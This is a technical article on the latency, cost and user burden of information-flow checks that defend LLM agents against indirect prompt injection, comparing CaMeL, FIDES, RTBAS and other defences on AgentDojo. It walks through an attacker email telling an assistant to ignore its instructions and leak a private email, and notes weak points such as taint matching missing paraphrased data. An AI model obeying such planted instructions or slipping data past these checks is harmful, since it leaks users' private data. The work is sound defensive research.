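# The latency and user burden of runtime information-flow checks in LLM agents

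## How information-flow checks work in an agent, and where they cost something

An information-flow check is a security test that runs inside an AI agent. Before each action, such as sending an email or writing a file, the check applies a fixed rule based on how trustworthy the data behind the action is and who may see that data. The action then goes ahead, stops, or waits for the user's approval. Computer scientists have applied the technique to ordinary programs since the 1970s, and several groups have adapted it to agents in the last few years. It is attractive because its guarantee holds even when an attacker fools the language model. However, the checks add delay and computation, interrupt the user, and prevent the agent from finishing some legitimate tasks.

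### The agent and the attack

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools such as email, files, a browser or a shell. On each turn, the program sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the tools. The model replies with either text for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with given arguments. The model cannot run tools itself, so the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer.

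*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an office example. A user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. The mailbox contains an email from an attacker, which tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model obeys, the assistant leaks a private email through no fault of the user.

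In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in data that the agent will later fetch. The attack works because a language model receives everything as text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that models lack a formal way to tell instructions from data.

Developers can train the model to resist malicious instructions in the text it reads, warn it about them in its standing instructions, or filter the text first. These defenses lower the odds of a successful attack but don't eliminate the risk. Developers can also make the agent ask the user before every consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code works roughly this way, running read-only calls freely and requiring the user's approval for others. This approach can produce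 many prompts, and approval fatigue sets in as they accumulate. An information-flow check is meant to ask the user only about actions that a rule cannot clear.

### Labels, the join rule and the policy check

The check starts when a tool fetches data and labels it. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label marks it as public or secret or, for finer control, lists who may read it. For an email, that list would naturally be the sender and recipients. The program then passes the labels on to anything the agent derives from the data, which is called taint tracking.

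When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes a label at least as restrictive as either of them. Formally, labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join. If z derives from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ℓ(x) is the label of x and ⊔ is the join. For integrity, trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted. For reader lists the join is the intersection, since only someone who could read both sources may read what came out of them.

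Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the rule with an example that involves no attacker. A user, Alex, asks an agent to answer some email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has emailed to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco automatically. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have replied without asking anyone.

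Label tracking is coarse in language models because nobody can say in general which parts of a long input shaped a model's answer. The standard method therefore gives the answer the join of the labels on everything in the model's context, meaning all the text it has received so far. A single untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, along with every tool call the model proposes afterwards. Some methods produce more precise labels by running the model again with and without a given input to see whether that input made a difference, but this requires additional model calls.

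The policy check comes just before a tool runs. A proposed call has a label ℓ for the decision to make it and a label ℓᵢ for each argument. The tool's policy sets a ceiling for each of these, π for the decision and πᵢ for the arguments, and the call passes if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i,

where ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". Kolluri and colleagues hold that two policies suffice in most practical settings. The trusted-action policy allows a call if the model decided on it in a trusted context and the arguments that matter are trusted too. The permitted-flow policy allows a call that sends data out if every recipient is on the data's reader list. In their system, consequential tools must meet the trusted-action policy, tools that send data out may meet either one, and harmless tools face no condition at all.

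In the Project X example, suppose the assistant fetches two progress reports, one from Priya and one from Marco, both copied to the manager, along with the attacker's email, which went only to the user. The tool labels all three untrusted because they come from outside the user's control. Once the model has read them, its context is untrusted and the reader list has shrunk to the user, the only person with access to all three. The attacker's forwarding request fails both policies because the context is untrusted and the outside address is not on the list. The summary that the user asked the assistant to email to the manager also fails, because the manager never received the attacker's message and so is not on the list either. Without that message, the list would have been {user, manager}, and the permitted-flow policy would have allowed the summary.

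How to handle a call that fails the check is a separate choice. Microsoft's policy engine returns one of three decisions: allow, deny, or ask a human. In the Project X case, "ask" prompts the user once for the summary and once for the attacker's request. Both calls fail for the same reasons, so the user must approve the first and refuse the second. "Deny" blocks both. In Costa and colleagues' system, the program returns a refusal to the model as the tool call's result, so the agent can try another approach.

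The guarantee assumes a trustworthy user, trustworthy tools, correct labels and sensible policies, and it covers only direct flows of data. Someone who can watch which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the secrets it has read. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would prevent such inferences. They rejected it, giving up some security to keep the agent usable, because in practice it would forbid an agent that has read anything secret from calling any tool with publicly visible effects.

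### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In the example, the legitimate email ran into trouble because the model that chose the actions had also read the attacker's text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the two jobs. A privileged model plans and has the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them sits a controller, a piece of ordinary software that stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the planning model only their names. Applied to Project X, with a policy check added at the end, the arrangement runs as follows:

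1. The planning model requests the recent emails. The controller fetches them and stores them as $VAR1.
2. The planning model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller hands the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The planning model requests an email to the manager with $VAR2 as the body. The controller runs the policy check, fills in the text and sends it.

The attacker's instruction has reached only a model that cannot act on it, so the planning model's context has stayed trusted. Its decision to send an email and its choice of recipient therefore count as trusted. If the trusted-action policy allows an untrusted message body, the call passes and the user sees no prompt.

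An attacker can still corrupt what the quarantined model returns. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent defences, states that under this arrangement an injection cannot add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong. A wrong answer may still be harmful, since the quarantined model could return an empty summary or, as *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, a draft that encodes sensitive data or contains new injections aimed at the user's colleagues. Labels therefore remain useful after the split. In one example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an agent without labels lets the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the agent then sends as planned.

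Some tasks are harder because the plan depends on what the text contains. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. No fixed list of steps works for every mailbox. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, and the two best-known descendants of Willison's proposal handle them differently. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan before any outside data arrives. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides a tool result only when showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can open a variable later, but doing so taints the context. FIDES can also have the quarantined model answer only yes or no. The planner then receives one bit from untrusted text, which is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may reasonably allow it.

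Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" and expected it to make assistants much more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. It also adds model calls, which take time and cost money.

### AgentDojo, the usual test bed

Most measurements of these burdens come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated workplaces: 40 in an office suite with email, calendar and cloud files, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. Typical tasks are paying a bill described in a file and inviting someone to Slack whose address is on a web page. Agents have 74 tools. Each workplace also has injection tasks, which are attackers' goals such as sending money to a stranger's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace. The original version had 629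 pairs. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) describes, has 949, and all the added pairs are in the office suite.

Program code determines success by inspecting the agent's answer and the state of the simulated workplace before and after the run. The designers chose code over a language model because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the model. Researchers can also run the user tasks with no attacker present. These runs matter most for measuring the burden of the checks, because any block or prompt that interrupts an acceptable action in them is a false alarm.

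AgentDojo has two weaknesses as a measure of the burden these checks impose. Its tasks average only three steps, according to *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark. Burdens that build up over a long session, as when a context stays tainted for an afternoon's work, will therefore hardly show in the results. AgentDojo also lacks labels, so researchers have to supply their own. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one injection task targets it, so one attack placed in an email body makes all email bodies untrusted. They note that more generous choices are defensible, since mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, for instance. Different labels would change the measured burden of the same check.

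### From research to a product feature

These checks have begun to move from research into products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES now ships as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. A failed check leads to a block by default, but developers can set it to trigger an approval request instead. A dry-run mode tracks labels without stopping anything, so developers can estimate the false alarms before they turn enforcement on. Microsoft also worked with GitHub on a version for Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, where it must be enabled through an experimental setting and covers only some tools. By mid-November, Microsoft had added an experimental labelling option to the Agent Framework feature, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

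According to the announcement, the feature adds some overhead to every tool call, hiding untrusted text requires a second model call, and labelling may slow down anyone who is still prototyping. Once an untrusted item enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it.

According to the announcement, output from an unlabelled tool is trusted by default, but Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted. A trusted default spares the user some prompts but lets an attack through whenever a developer forgets a label. With an untrusted default, the same mistake causes extra blocks.

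Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, name runtime overhead and overly cautious labels as open problems for information-flow checks, and decision fatigue as one for human approval. Kolluri and colleagues add lost tasks and higher token use. With the set-up work included, the costs are these:

- Delay is the extra time a task takes because of the check, and it arises only where the check lies on the critical path, the steps that must finish before the agent can continue.
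- Tokens and money are the additional text that models read and write because of the check, counted in the units by which providers bill, and the resulting charge.
- Permission prompts are the occasions on which the agent stops and requests the user's approval for an action.
- Human time and attention are the minutes people spend on reading and answering those prompts, and the concentration they lose on other work.
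- Lost tasks are legitimate tasks that the agent would have completed without the check and fails to complete with it.
- Labelling and policy work is the effort developers and administrators put into marking data sources, writing rules for how each tool passes labels on, and deciding what each tool may do.

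## Added latency: which parts of a check delay the agent

Added latency is the time a check adds to an agent's critical path, which is different from the total computation the check uses. If two model calls run in parallel, the provider bills for the tokens of both, but the agent waits only for the slower one. A check that runs after the agent has finished uses tokens but doesn't delay the agent. Added latency also excludes the time a user takes to answer a permission prompt. That wait can be longer than any software delay, but it depends on the person, so it makes sense to measure it separately.

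For a single task, the added latency is roughly

ΔL = N·c + M·m + K·p.

Here N is the number of tool calls the check examines, and c is the time it takes to compare the labels for one of them. M is the number of extra model calls the defence makes, for instance to work out labels or read hidden text, and m is their average duration. K is the number of extra turns the planning model takes, and p is their average duration. Work that overlaps with something the agent would have waited for anyway doesn't count.

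The formula is only approximate. A defence may lengthen the instructions the model reads on every turn, which slows every call a little. It may also block a task. A blocked task can finish sooner than a successful one, so an average over all runs can make a strict check look faster than it is.

### Comparing labels by rule

Comparing labels takes almost no time. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) timed ARM (Agentic Reference Monitor), a prototype that sits between an agent and its tools. ARM records the session as a graph that links each tool call to its inputs and outputs. When the agent proposes a new call, ARM searches back through the graph for the least trusted data that the call depends on, and blocks the call if the trust level is too low. It also applies simpler rules, such as refusing access to password files and blocking arguments that look like credentials. The whole sequence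 took a median of less than 1 ms over 100 runs in each of three attack scenarios on an Apple M4 Pro computer.

The search time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Chinaei cautions against extrapolating from sessions with tens of tool calls to much longer ones, but if the proportion held, a graph a hundred times larger would take at most about 100 ms to search. The fastest model calls in the range Chinaei gives also take about 100 ms.

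*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar time for a different kind of rule. The system expresses an agent's intended action as logical constraints. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, then tests the action against fixed safety rules. The core formal computation took 0.44 ms on average in a test with multi-step money transfers, not counting the time needed to turn the action into constraints.

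ARM's timing has a similar gap because it covers only the N·c term of the formula. The surrounding program has to supply ARM with a record of which data went into each call and how far to trust each tool's output. Chinaei used hand-built scenarios that already included this information, and did not run a benchmark with a frontier model in the loop.

Software can supply some of the missing links without calling a model. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches each argument of a proposed call against the values the agent has already received. If an agent copies an account number from an email into a payment, the match connects the payment to the email. It also searches for sensitive values in a fixed set of re-encodings, but it can't recognise a value that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. This is a serious gap because agents often summarise or rewrite what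 they read.

### Asking a model what an output depended on

Joining the labels of the whole context avoids this gap and needs no extra model calls, but it treats every input as if it influenced the output. Some defences therefore use a model to estimate which inputs did.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, built one such defence at Carnegie Mellon University. It works as follows:

1. The program divides the conversation into regions, each with its own label. In an email, for example, the subject and body might be untrusted while the sender's address is trusted.
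2. A component called a screener picks out the regions that matter for the agent's next message.
3. The program joins the labels of those regions.
4. The program masks every region whose label is more restrictive than the joined label.
5. The agent's model writes its next message from what remains. If the message contains a tool call that the joined label doesn't permit, the program asks the user to confirm it.

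The masking protects the agent when the screener makes a mistake. If the screener overlooks a malicious email and selects only trusted regions, the program masks the email, so the model never reads it. A mistake can still cause a needless prompt or hide information that the task requires.

Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One, the model judge, is a language model that reads the conversation with a numbered marker around each region and must return a list of region numbers. It receives its instructions before and after the conversation. The agent's model can't start writing until the judge has finished. The judge runs before every message, including the final answer, so a task with n tool calls made one at a time needs n + 1 extra model calls.

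The attention screener analyses an output, so the agent's model first drafts its next message from the full conversation. A small open model then processes the conversation and the draft. It calculates attention scores, which estimate how much harder each token of the draft would be to predict if a given token of the input were missing. The program summarises the scores for each region, and a small neural network uses the summaries to decide whether the draft depended on that region. After the masking, the agent's model writes the message again.

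In the experiments, the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, so the screener used the small open model, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, to calculate attention scores. Zhong and colleagues trained the neural network on 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, and it classified 81% of the test data correctly.

They measured the cost of both screeners on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They also included Tool Filter, a simpler defence in which a model reads the user's request and removes the tools that the task doesn't need. The averages per task were:

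| Defence | Time | Time relative to no defence | Price | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.37 s | 1.00 | $0.0147 | 2,710 |
| Tool Filter | 4.88 s | 1.12 | $0.0087 | 1,505 |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 8.73 s | 2.00 | $0.0275 | 5,049 |
| RTBAS, model judge | 9.71 s | 2.22 | $0.0317 | 5,852 |

The attention screener added 4.36 s, which almost exactly doubled the undefended agent's running time. The increase comes from the draft, since GPT-4o writes every message twice. Zhong and colleagues say that the local models and the classifier add minimal overhead, and the timings are consistent with that.

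Token counts are a poor substitute for timings. Tool Filter cut tokens by 44% and the price by 41%, but the tasks took 12% longer. It makes one extra model call for each user request, and the agent has to wait for the answer. Every later call is shorter, presumably because the program no longer sends descriptions of the tools it has removed, but on these tasks that did not make up for the initial wait.

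The runs include no time spent waiting for a user, because the program skipped tool calls that broke the policy instead of asking anyone. In real use, some of these calls would trigger a confirmation prompt and stop the task until the user answered. Skipping a call also changes what the agent does next, so the defended and undefended runs may not involve the same work.

The overhead ratio would probably be lower with real tools. AgentDojo's tools are simulated and return almost at once, so nearly all of the 4.37 s is model time. If the tools in a task took another 5 s, the attention screener would still add 4.36 s, but the ratio would fall from 2.0 to about 1.5. However, a screener that runs before each of the agent's messages would add more seconds to longer tasks. Zhong and colleagues counted an average of 8.9 messages per banking case and 15.6 per Slack case. The absolute times also reflect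 GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the number of extra calls is a better guide to the delay the same design would add today.

Other ways of tracing influence can require many more calls. Zhong and colleagues estimate that an earlier method, which reruns the model on different subsets of its input, needs 16 to 64 extra calls for typical sets of labels. Those calls could in principle run in parallel, which would keep the delay modest, but the bill would still be large. Chinaei describes two systems, AgentSentry and CausalArmor, that test an agent's decision with and without a suspicious input. They can allow actions that ARM would block, but they need extra model calls.

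A system can also control what the model sees while it writes each sensitive argument, so that nobody has to reconstruct the influence afterwards. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) takes this approach. In its strictest mode, the model writes each protected field, such as a recipient or a file path, in a separate run whose prompt contains only trusted text and values approved for that field. Model servers normally save time by reusing their work on text they have already processed and by handling several requests together. The strict mode does neither, so a call with four protected fields requires four separate runs that each start from scratch.

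### Extra turns for the planner

A planner that can't read untrusted text may need more steps to do the same job. Costa and colleagues work through three small tasks with and without FIDES's hiding mechanism. The tool calls in the table below come from their examples. The model calls are derived from the agent loop, which needs one planner call for each tool call and one for the final answer, plus one call to the quarantined model for each question about hidden text.

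| Task | Tool calls, unprotected | Tool calls, FIDES | Model calls, unprotected | Model calls, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward three emails to a colleague on Slack | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Summarise three emails and send the summary | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Find a meeting request in three emails and add it to the calendar | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Forwarding the emails adds no turns or calls because the planner can pass them by variable name. Summarizing them adds one turn and one quarantined call because the planner has to query the quarantined model. The calendar task takes five tool calls: the planner fetches the emails, queries the quarantined model about whether they contain a meeting request, opens the yes-or-no answer, queries the model again for the details, and creates the event.

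Suppose every model call takes 2 s and the tools respond instantly. The calendar task would then take 6 s without protection and 16 s with FIDES. Five label comparisons at under 1 ms each would account for less than 5 ms of the 10 s difference.

Only a minority of AgentDojo tasks can be done with little added latency. Costa and colleagues sorted the benchmark's 97 tasks by hand, and their percentages imply that only 26 can be done by passing variables along. The other 71, including all 20 travel tasks, require the quarantined model or a planner that looks at the data before choosing its next step.

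The planner can also waste turns. In the FIDES experiments, GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, which delayed some tasks and caused others to fail. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, used the variables more reliably. However, reasoning models write more text before each answer, so they may take fewer turns but spend longer on each.

Refusals also add turns, because the planner has to try something else. ARM blocks the first tool call after a refusal too, in case the agent is passing on what it learned from being refused, so one refusal can lead to another.

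### Whether the overhead is negligible

Chinaei calls ARM's overhead negligible compared with the time that agents already spend on model calls. As an argument about information-flow checks in general, the reasoning would go like this:

1. Comparing labels takes less than 1 ms.
2. A model call takes between 100 ms and several seconds.
3. An agent that makes one tool call at a time needs at least one model call for each.
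4. The comparison therefore adds at most about 1% to the running time, and usually much less.
5. So protecting an agent with information-flow checks adds negligible latency.

The measurements support everything up to the 1% figure. The final step also assumes that comparing labels is the only work the defence adds to the critical path. This is false for both RTBAS and FIDES. RTBAS uses model calls to decide which labels apply. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues acknowledge that calls to the quarantined model add turns, which increases latency and token use, and say they have not optimised the system for efficiency.

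The premise does hold for the simplest design, in which each tool labels its own output, the program joins the labels of everything in the context, and the planner reads all text directly. M is then zero, and K is zero until something is refused. Such an agent runs at almost full speed, but once it has read an outside email, it starts to block actions or ask the user about them. More precise labels and hiding text from the planner both reduce this problem, but in the designs above both add model calls. A check that adds almost no computing time will therefore usually lead to more user prompts or unfinished tasks.

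The assumption that label tracking adds a small, fixed delay fits ordinary software better than agents. Costa and colleagues cite TaintDroid, which tracked private data through Android apps in real time, as a precedent for their decision to track only direct flows of data. In a conventional program, each instruction specifies which values it combines, so the tracker can calculate the new label by rule. The delay comes from doing this a huge number of times. An agent makes only a handful of tool calls, so applying the rule takes almost no time. The slow part is determining what the model's output depended on, which an ordinary program's instructions already specify. A slowdown measured on phones is therefore a poor guide to the slowdown in agents.

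Faster models will reduce the delay in seconds. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers generation speeds from a conventional 20 ms per token to 1 ms per token on the fastest services. A screener that writes 100 tokens would take 2 s at the slower speed and 0.1 s at the faster one, plus the time to read its input. The agent's own calls would speed up too, so a defence that doubles the number of model calls would still roughly double the model time. Whether that matters depends on whether the user minds the relative or the absolute delay, but few people would notice an extra 0.1 s per step.

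### Taking work off the critical path

Some of the added latency comes from unoptimised software. FIDES lets the planner ask the quarantined model only one question at a time, and Costa and colleagues suggest batching several questions into one call. In the calendar task, the quarantined model could report whether there is a meeting request and extract the details in the same call. The program would store the two answers separately, and the planner would open only the yes-or-no answer. This would save one turn and one quarantined call, reducing the total from eight model calls to six, but it would waste some work when there is no meeting. If questions about different emails were batched, an injection in one email could corrupt the answers about the others.

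FIDES also runs one tool call at a time, although current models can request several at once. An agent that needs both the mailbox and the calendar could fetch them in a single turn. This works only when the planner doesn't need the result of one call to decide on the other.

Zhong and colleagues suggest having a smaller model write the attention screener's draft, since the user never sees it. They also considered small models as judges, but in their early experiments local ones struggled as general-purpose screeners. Training them on the particular task might help. Because of the masking, a weaker screener would not let attacks through, but it could cause more needless prompts and failed tasks.

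Speculative execution hides a delay by starting work before it is known to be needed. Chen and colleagues apply it to slow tools. While the agent's model is still writing, their system predicts an upcoming tool call and runs it in an isolated copy of the environment. If the model then makes exactly that call and the environment has not changed, the system uses the result. Otherwise it discards the copy. The system also predicts what a slow tool will return, so the model can continue before the tool finishes.

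In replays of recorded command-line tasks, this reduced the average running time by 11.8% at 20 ms per token and by 32.5% at 1 ms per token. It took extra computation, with up to eight isolated copies and five guessed results at a time. The predicted next action matched 20.9% of the time, but a chain of five matched only 1.2% of the time, so the system predicts individual slow calls instead of long chains.

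These savings come from hiding tool time, and Chen and colleagues did not test security checks. But the same method could hide a check's delay if the program started the tool in an isolated copy while the screener was still running, and released the result only if the call passed. If a check takes m seconds and the tool takes T seconds, the added wait would fall from m to m − T, or to zero if the tool takes longer than the check. The attention screener seems well suited to this because its draft already contains a likely tool call.

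This would be of limited help because most tool calls are too short to cover the time a model call takes. In the recorded tasks, 83% of the calls finished in under a second, and the other 17% accounted for 97% of all tool time. More importantly, the method works only for effects that the system can isolate and undo, and Chen and colleagues exclude all others. Deleting a copy of the environment can't take back an email or a bank transfer, and checks matter most for calls like these. Even fetching a web page can leak a secret if the address contains it.

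The remaining option is to audit the agent after it has finished. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) does this with a system called NeuroTaint, which uses the run's log to reconstruct how outside data reached risky tool calls, including data that the agent stored in one session and used in another. NeuroTaint first looks for copied text and for passages with similar meaning. If it finds neither, but the log shows that untrusted data was available when the agent made the call, it replaces that data with a neutral placeholder and asks a model whether the agent would still have made the call.

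The audit does not delay the agent, so ΔL is zero, although the audit takes time and costs money. It took an average of 0.25 s per unit of execution, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model. Each risky call that reaches this stage needs one question to the auditing model for every suspicious source, and these questions used 457 tokens on average.

An audit after the run, such as NeuroTaint's, can't stop an action, so it flags a payment only after the money has gone. It records which source influenced which action, so that someone can reverse the damage where possible and tighten the policy for the next run. That may be enough for an edit to a file with a saved history. For payments and outgoing messages, the check has to finish before the call runs, and the agent has to wait for it.

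## Why published overhead figures for one system disagree

Researchers usually express the cost of a check as an overhead ratio. If C₁ is the time a task takes with the check and C₀ is the time it takes without it, the ratio is

R = C₁ / C₀.

The same formula works for tokens and money. A ratio of 1 means the check adds nothing, and a ratio of 3 means it triples the total. But the ratio means little unless the researchers state which undefended agent they used as the baseline, which tasks and model they ran, how they combined many runs into one number, and which calls and tokens they counted. For CaMeL, these choices can move the ratio from under 2 to over 14.

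CaMeL is a good test case because several groups have measured it independently. Its planning model writes the whole plan as a program. An interpreter runs the program line by line, tracks where each value came from, checks each tool call and passes untrusted text to the quarantined model. If the program contains an error, the planning model rewrites it. The overhead therefore comes from writing programs, rewriting faulty ones and calling the quarantined model.

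### The figures side by side

Five of the papers that measured CaMeL each propose a rival defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Sanitizer, a language model that cleans each tool result before the agent reads it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns each decision with the instructions in outside data weakened, and blocks any tool call that the agent no longer makes. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) turns the user's request into a list of narrow permissions, which ordinary software checks before each call. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), short-lived worker agents read the tool results and return only the fields that the main agent requested. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) learns from past runs which actions are normal. It is a different system from the AgentSentry mentioned in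 the previous section.

The table gives their results for CaMeL. The ratios are calculated from the two columns before them.

| Measured by | Model and tasks | Quantity | CaMeL | Undefended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | Input tokens per task, median | 3,643 | 2,004 | 1.8 |
| | | Input tokens per task, mean | 13,463 | 3,764 | 3.6 |
| | | Output tokens per task, median | 585 | 271 | 2.2 |
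| | | Output tokens per task, mean | 1,843 | 303 | 6.1 |
| | GPT-4o, banking and Slack, benign | Mean time | 32.84 s | not given | – |
| | GPT-4o, banking and Slack, attacked | Mean time | 65.04 s | not given | – |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo, attacked | Mean time | 165.47 s | 11.48 s | 14.4 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo, attacked | Mean time | 105.44 s | 14.23 s | 7.4 |
| Li and colleagues (ToolFence) | Qwen3-max, 200 AgentDojo runs | Mean time | 81.7 s | 6.31 s | 12.95 |
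| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | Total tokens | 6.09 million | 0.82 million | 7.4 |
| Sequeira and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Time per run | 26.60 s | not given | – |

The published times alone differ by a factor of six. Two of the best-known comparisons also have no undefended baseline, so neither gives an overhead ratio. Sequeira and colleagues found CaMeL about 6.2 times slower in a comparison with Agent-Sentry and Progent, a defence that limits which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Progent took 4.26 s per run. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a 2.5-fold speed-up when they compared CaMeL with the Sanitizer.

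### Median, mean and total

Bhagwatkar and colleagues state that CaMeL needs 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent "for the median task". Their own token table doesn't support this. Dividing the medians gives 1.82 and 2.16, and dividing the means gives 3.58 and 6.08. Their figures for the Sanitizer, 0.51 and 2.67, exactly match the ratios of the medians, which suggests that they didn't use a different method for CaMeL, such as taking the median of the per-task ratios. The table is therefore the safer source for CaMeL.

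CaMeL's mean input is 3.7 times its median, compared with 1.9 times for the undefended agent. CaMeL uses fairly little input on a typical task, but a few tasks require an extremely large amount, which pulls up the mean.

Which statistic to use depends on whether the overhead falls on an organisation or a user. An organisation pays for all its tasks together, so the ratio of the totals, which equals the ratio of the means when both agents run the same tasks, predicts its bill. A user waits for one task at a time, so the median describes an ordinary wait and the 95th percentile, which one run in twenty exceeds, describes a bad one. None of the CaMeL measurements in the table includes a 95th percentile.

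### Which tokens count

A defence may use several models, and researchers don't always count all of them. He and colleagues include every model in their timings but count only the main agent's tokens. With AttriGuard on Gemini, the main agent used 12,804 input tokens, 7% more than the undefended agent, but the task took 2.8 times as long. A reader who saw only the token count would conclude that AttriGuard adds little overhead. The ToolFence paper also counts only the main agent's tokens, leaving out the model that writes the permissions and the one that reviews missing permissions.

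Tool descriptions are another source of disagreement. Bhagwatkar and colleagues left them out of the token counts for every defence because the provider's interface doesn't show how it converts them into tokens. Leaving out the same number of tokens from the defended and undefended agents moves the ratio between them further from 1. If the descriptions had added 8,000 tokens per task to both CaMeL and the undefended agent, the ratio of mean input tokens would have been 1.8 instead of 3.6.

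Leaving tool descriptions out of a token count can even change which defence appears to have low overhead. Tool Filter, which removes unneeded tool descriptions, cut total tokens by 44% in Zhong and colleagues' banking tests, but in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' table it uses 4.4 times as many input tokens on average as no defence. The two groups used different tasks, and the omission can't explain the whole gap, but a count that excludes tool descriptions misses the main way Tool Filter reduces tokens.

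Input and output tokens also need separate columns, because providers generally charge more for output. On average, the Sanitizer used 46% fewer input tokens than the undefended agent but 5.5 times as many output tokens. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the Sanitizer costs about 1.8 times as much to run as the undefended agent, and CaMeL costs about 4.2 times as much.

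### Retries and failed runs

CaMeL's overhead depends on how many times it may rewrite a faulty program. A generous limit lets it complete more tasks but increases the overhead on tasks it never completes. Li and colleagues gave all the defences they tested the same retry policy and the same limit on tool calls. This is fair in one sense, but CaMeL's overhead ratio still depends on the limit they chose.

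Failed runs can also make a defence look fast. In He and colleagues' tests on Gemini, tasks took an average of 6.66 s with PIGuard, a classifier that flags suspicious tool results, and 11.48 s with no defence. He and colleagues attribute the low times of such filters to shorter contexts. But in those runs, the agent completed only 11% of the user tasks with PIGuard, compared with 33% without a defence. At least part of the apparent speed may come from agents that stopped early because they had lost information they needed.

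Discarding failed runs creates a different bias. Sequeira and colleagues tested Progent on recorded runs, keeping only those in which the agent completed the user's task or carried out the attacker's goal. CaMeL can't be tested on recordings because it replaces the agent's whole loop, so they ran it live on the same tasks. CaMeL's average therefore includes failed runs, which Progent's excludes. The recordings also don't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so Progent's average omits any extra turns that refusals would have caused.

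### Different settings of the same defence

Progent's overhead is even less certain than CaMeL's. Wen and colleagues report that Progent used 2.60 million tokens across AgentDojo, 3.2 times the undefended total. Sequeira and colleagues' measurements suggest that it adds almost no time. They calculate that the main version of Agent-Sentry adds only 0.073 s per run, and full runs took slightly less time with Progent (4.26 s) than with Agent-Sentry (4.30 s).

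The recordings explain part of the disagreement, and the policies may explain more. Sequeira and colleagues used fixed policies, which software can check without a model. Some of these came with Progent, and they wrote the others by hand. Progent can also have a model write the policies, which uses tokens. If Wen and colleagues used that option, both results could be correct.

Readers can easily confuse added time with total time. Agent-Sentry's defence adds 0.073 s, and the whole run takes 4.30 s. Comparing the 0.073 s with CaMeL's 26.60 s would make Agent-Sentry look 364 times faster.

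ToolFence's overhead depends on which permissions its reviewer has already approved. When the reviewer approves a new kind of permission, the system stores the pattern and can reuse it in later sessions. On the Agent Security Bench benchmark, an agent with ToolFence took 1.8 times as long as an undefended agent when ToolFence used these stored patterns, and 2.4 times as long when it did not. A new installation would presumably start near the higher figure. On AgentDojo, an agent with ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended one.

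### Models and tasks

He et al. ran CaMeL with two models on the same benchmark under the same attack, so their results come closest to isolating the effect of the model. The ratio was 14.4 with Gemini and 7.4 with Llama. CaMeL's main agent produced seven times as many output tokens with Gemini as with Llama, but the tasks took only 1.6 times as long, presumably because Gemini generates text faster. Times in seconds therefore depend on both the amount of work and the speed of the service.

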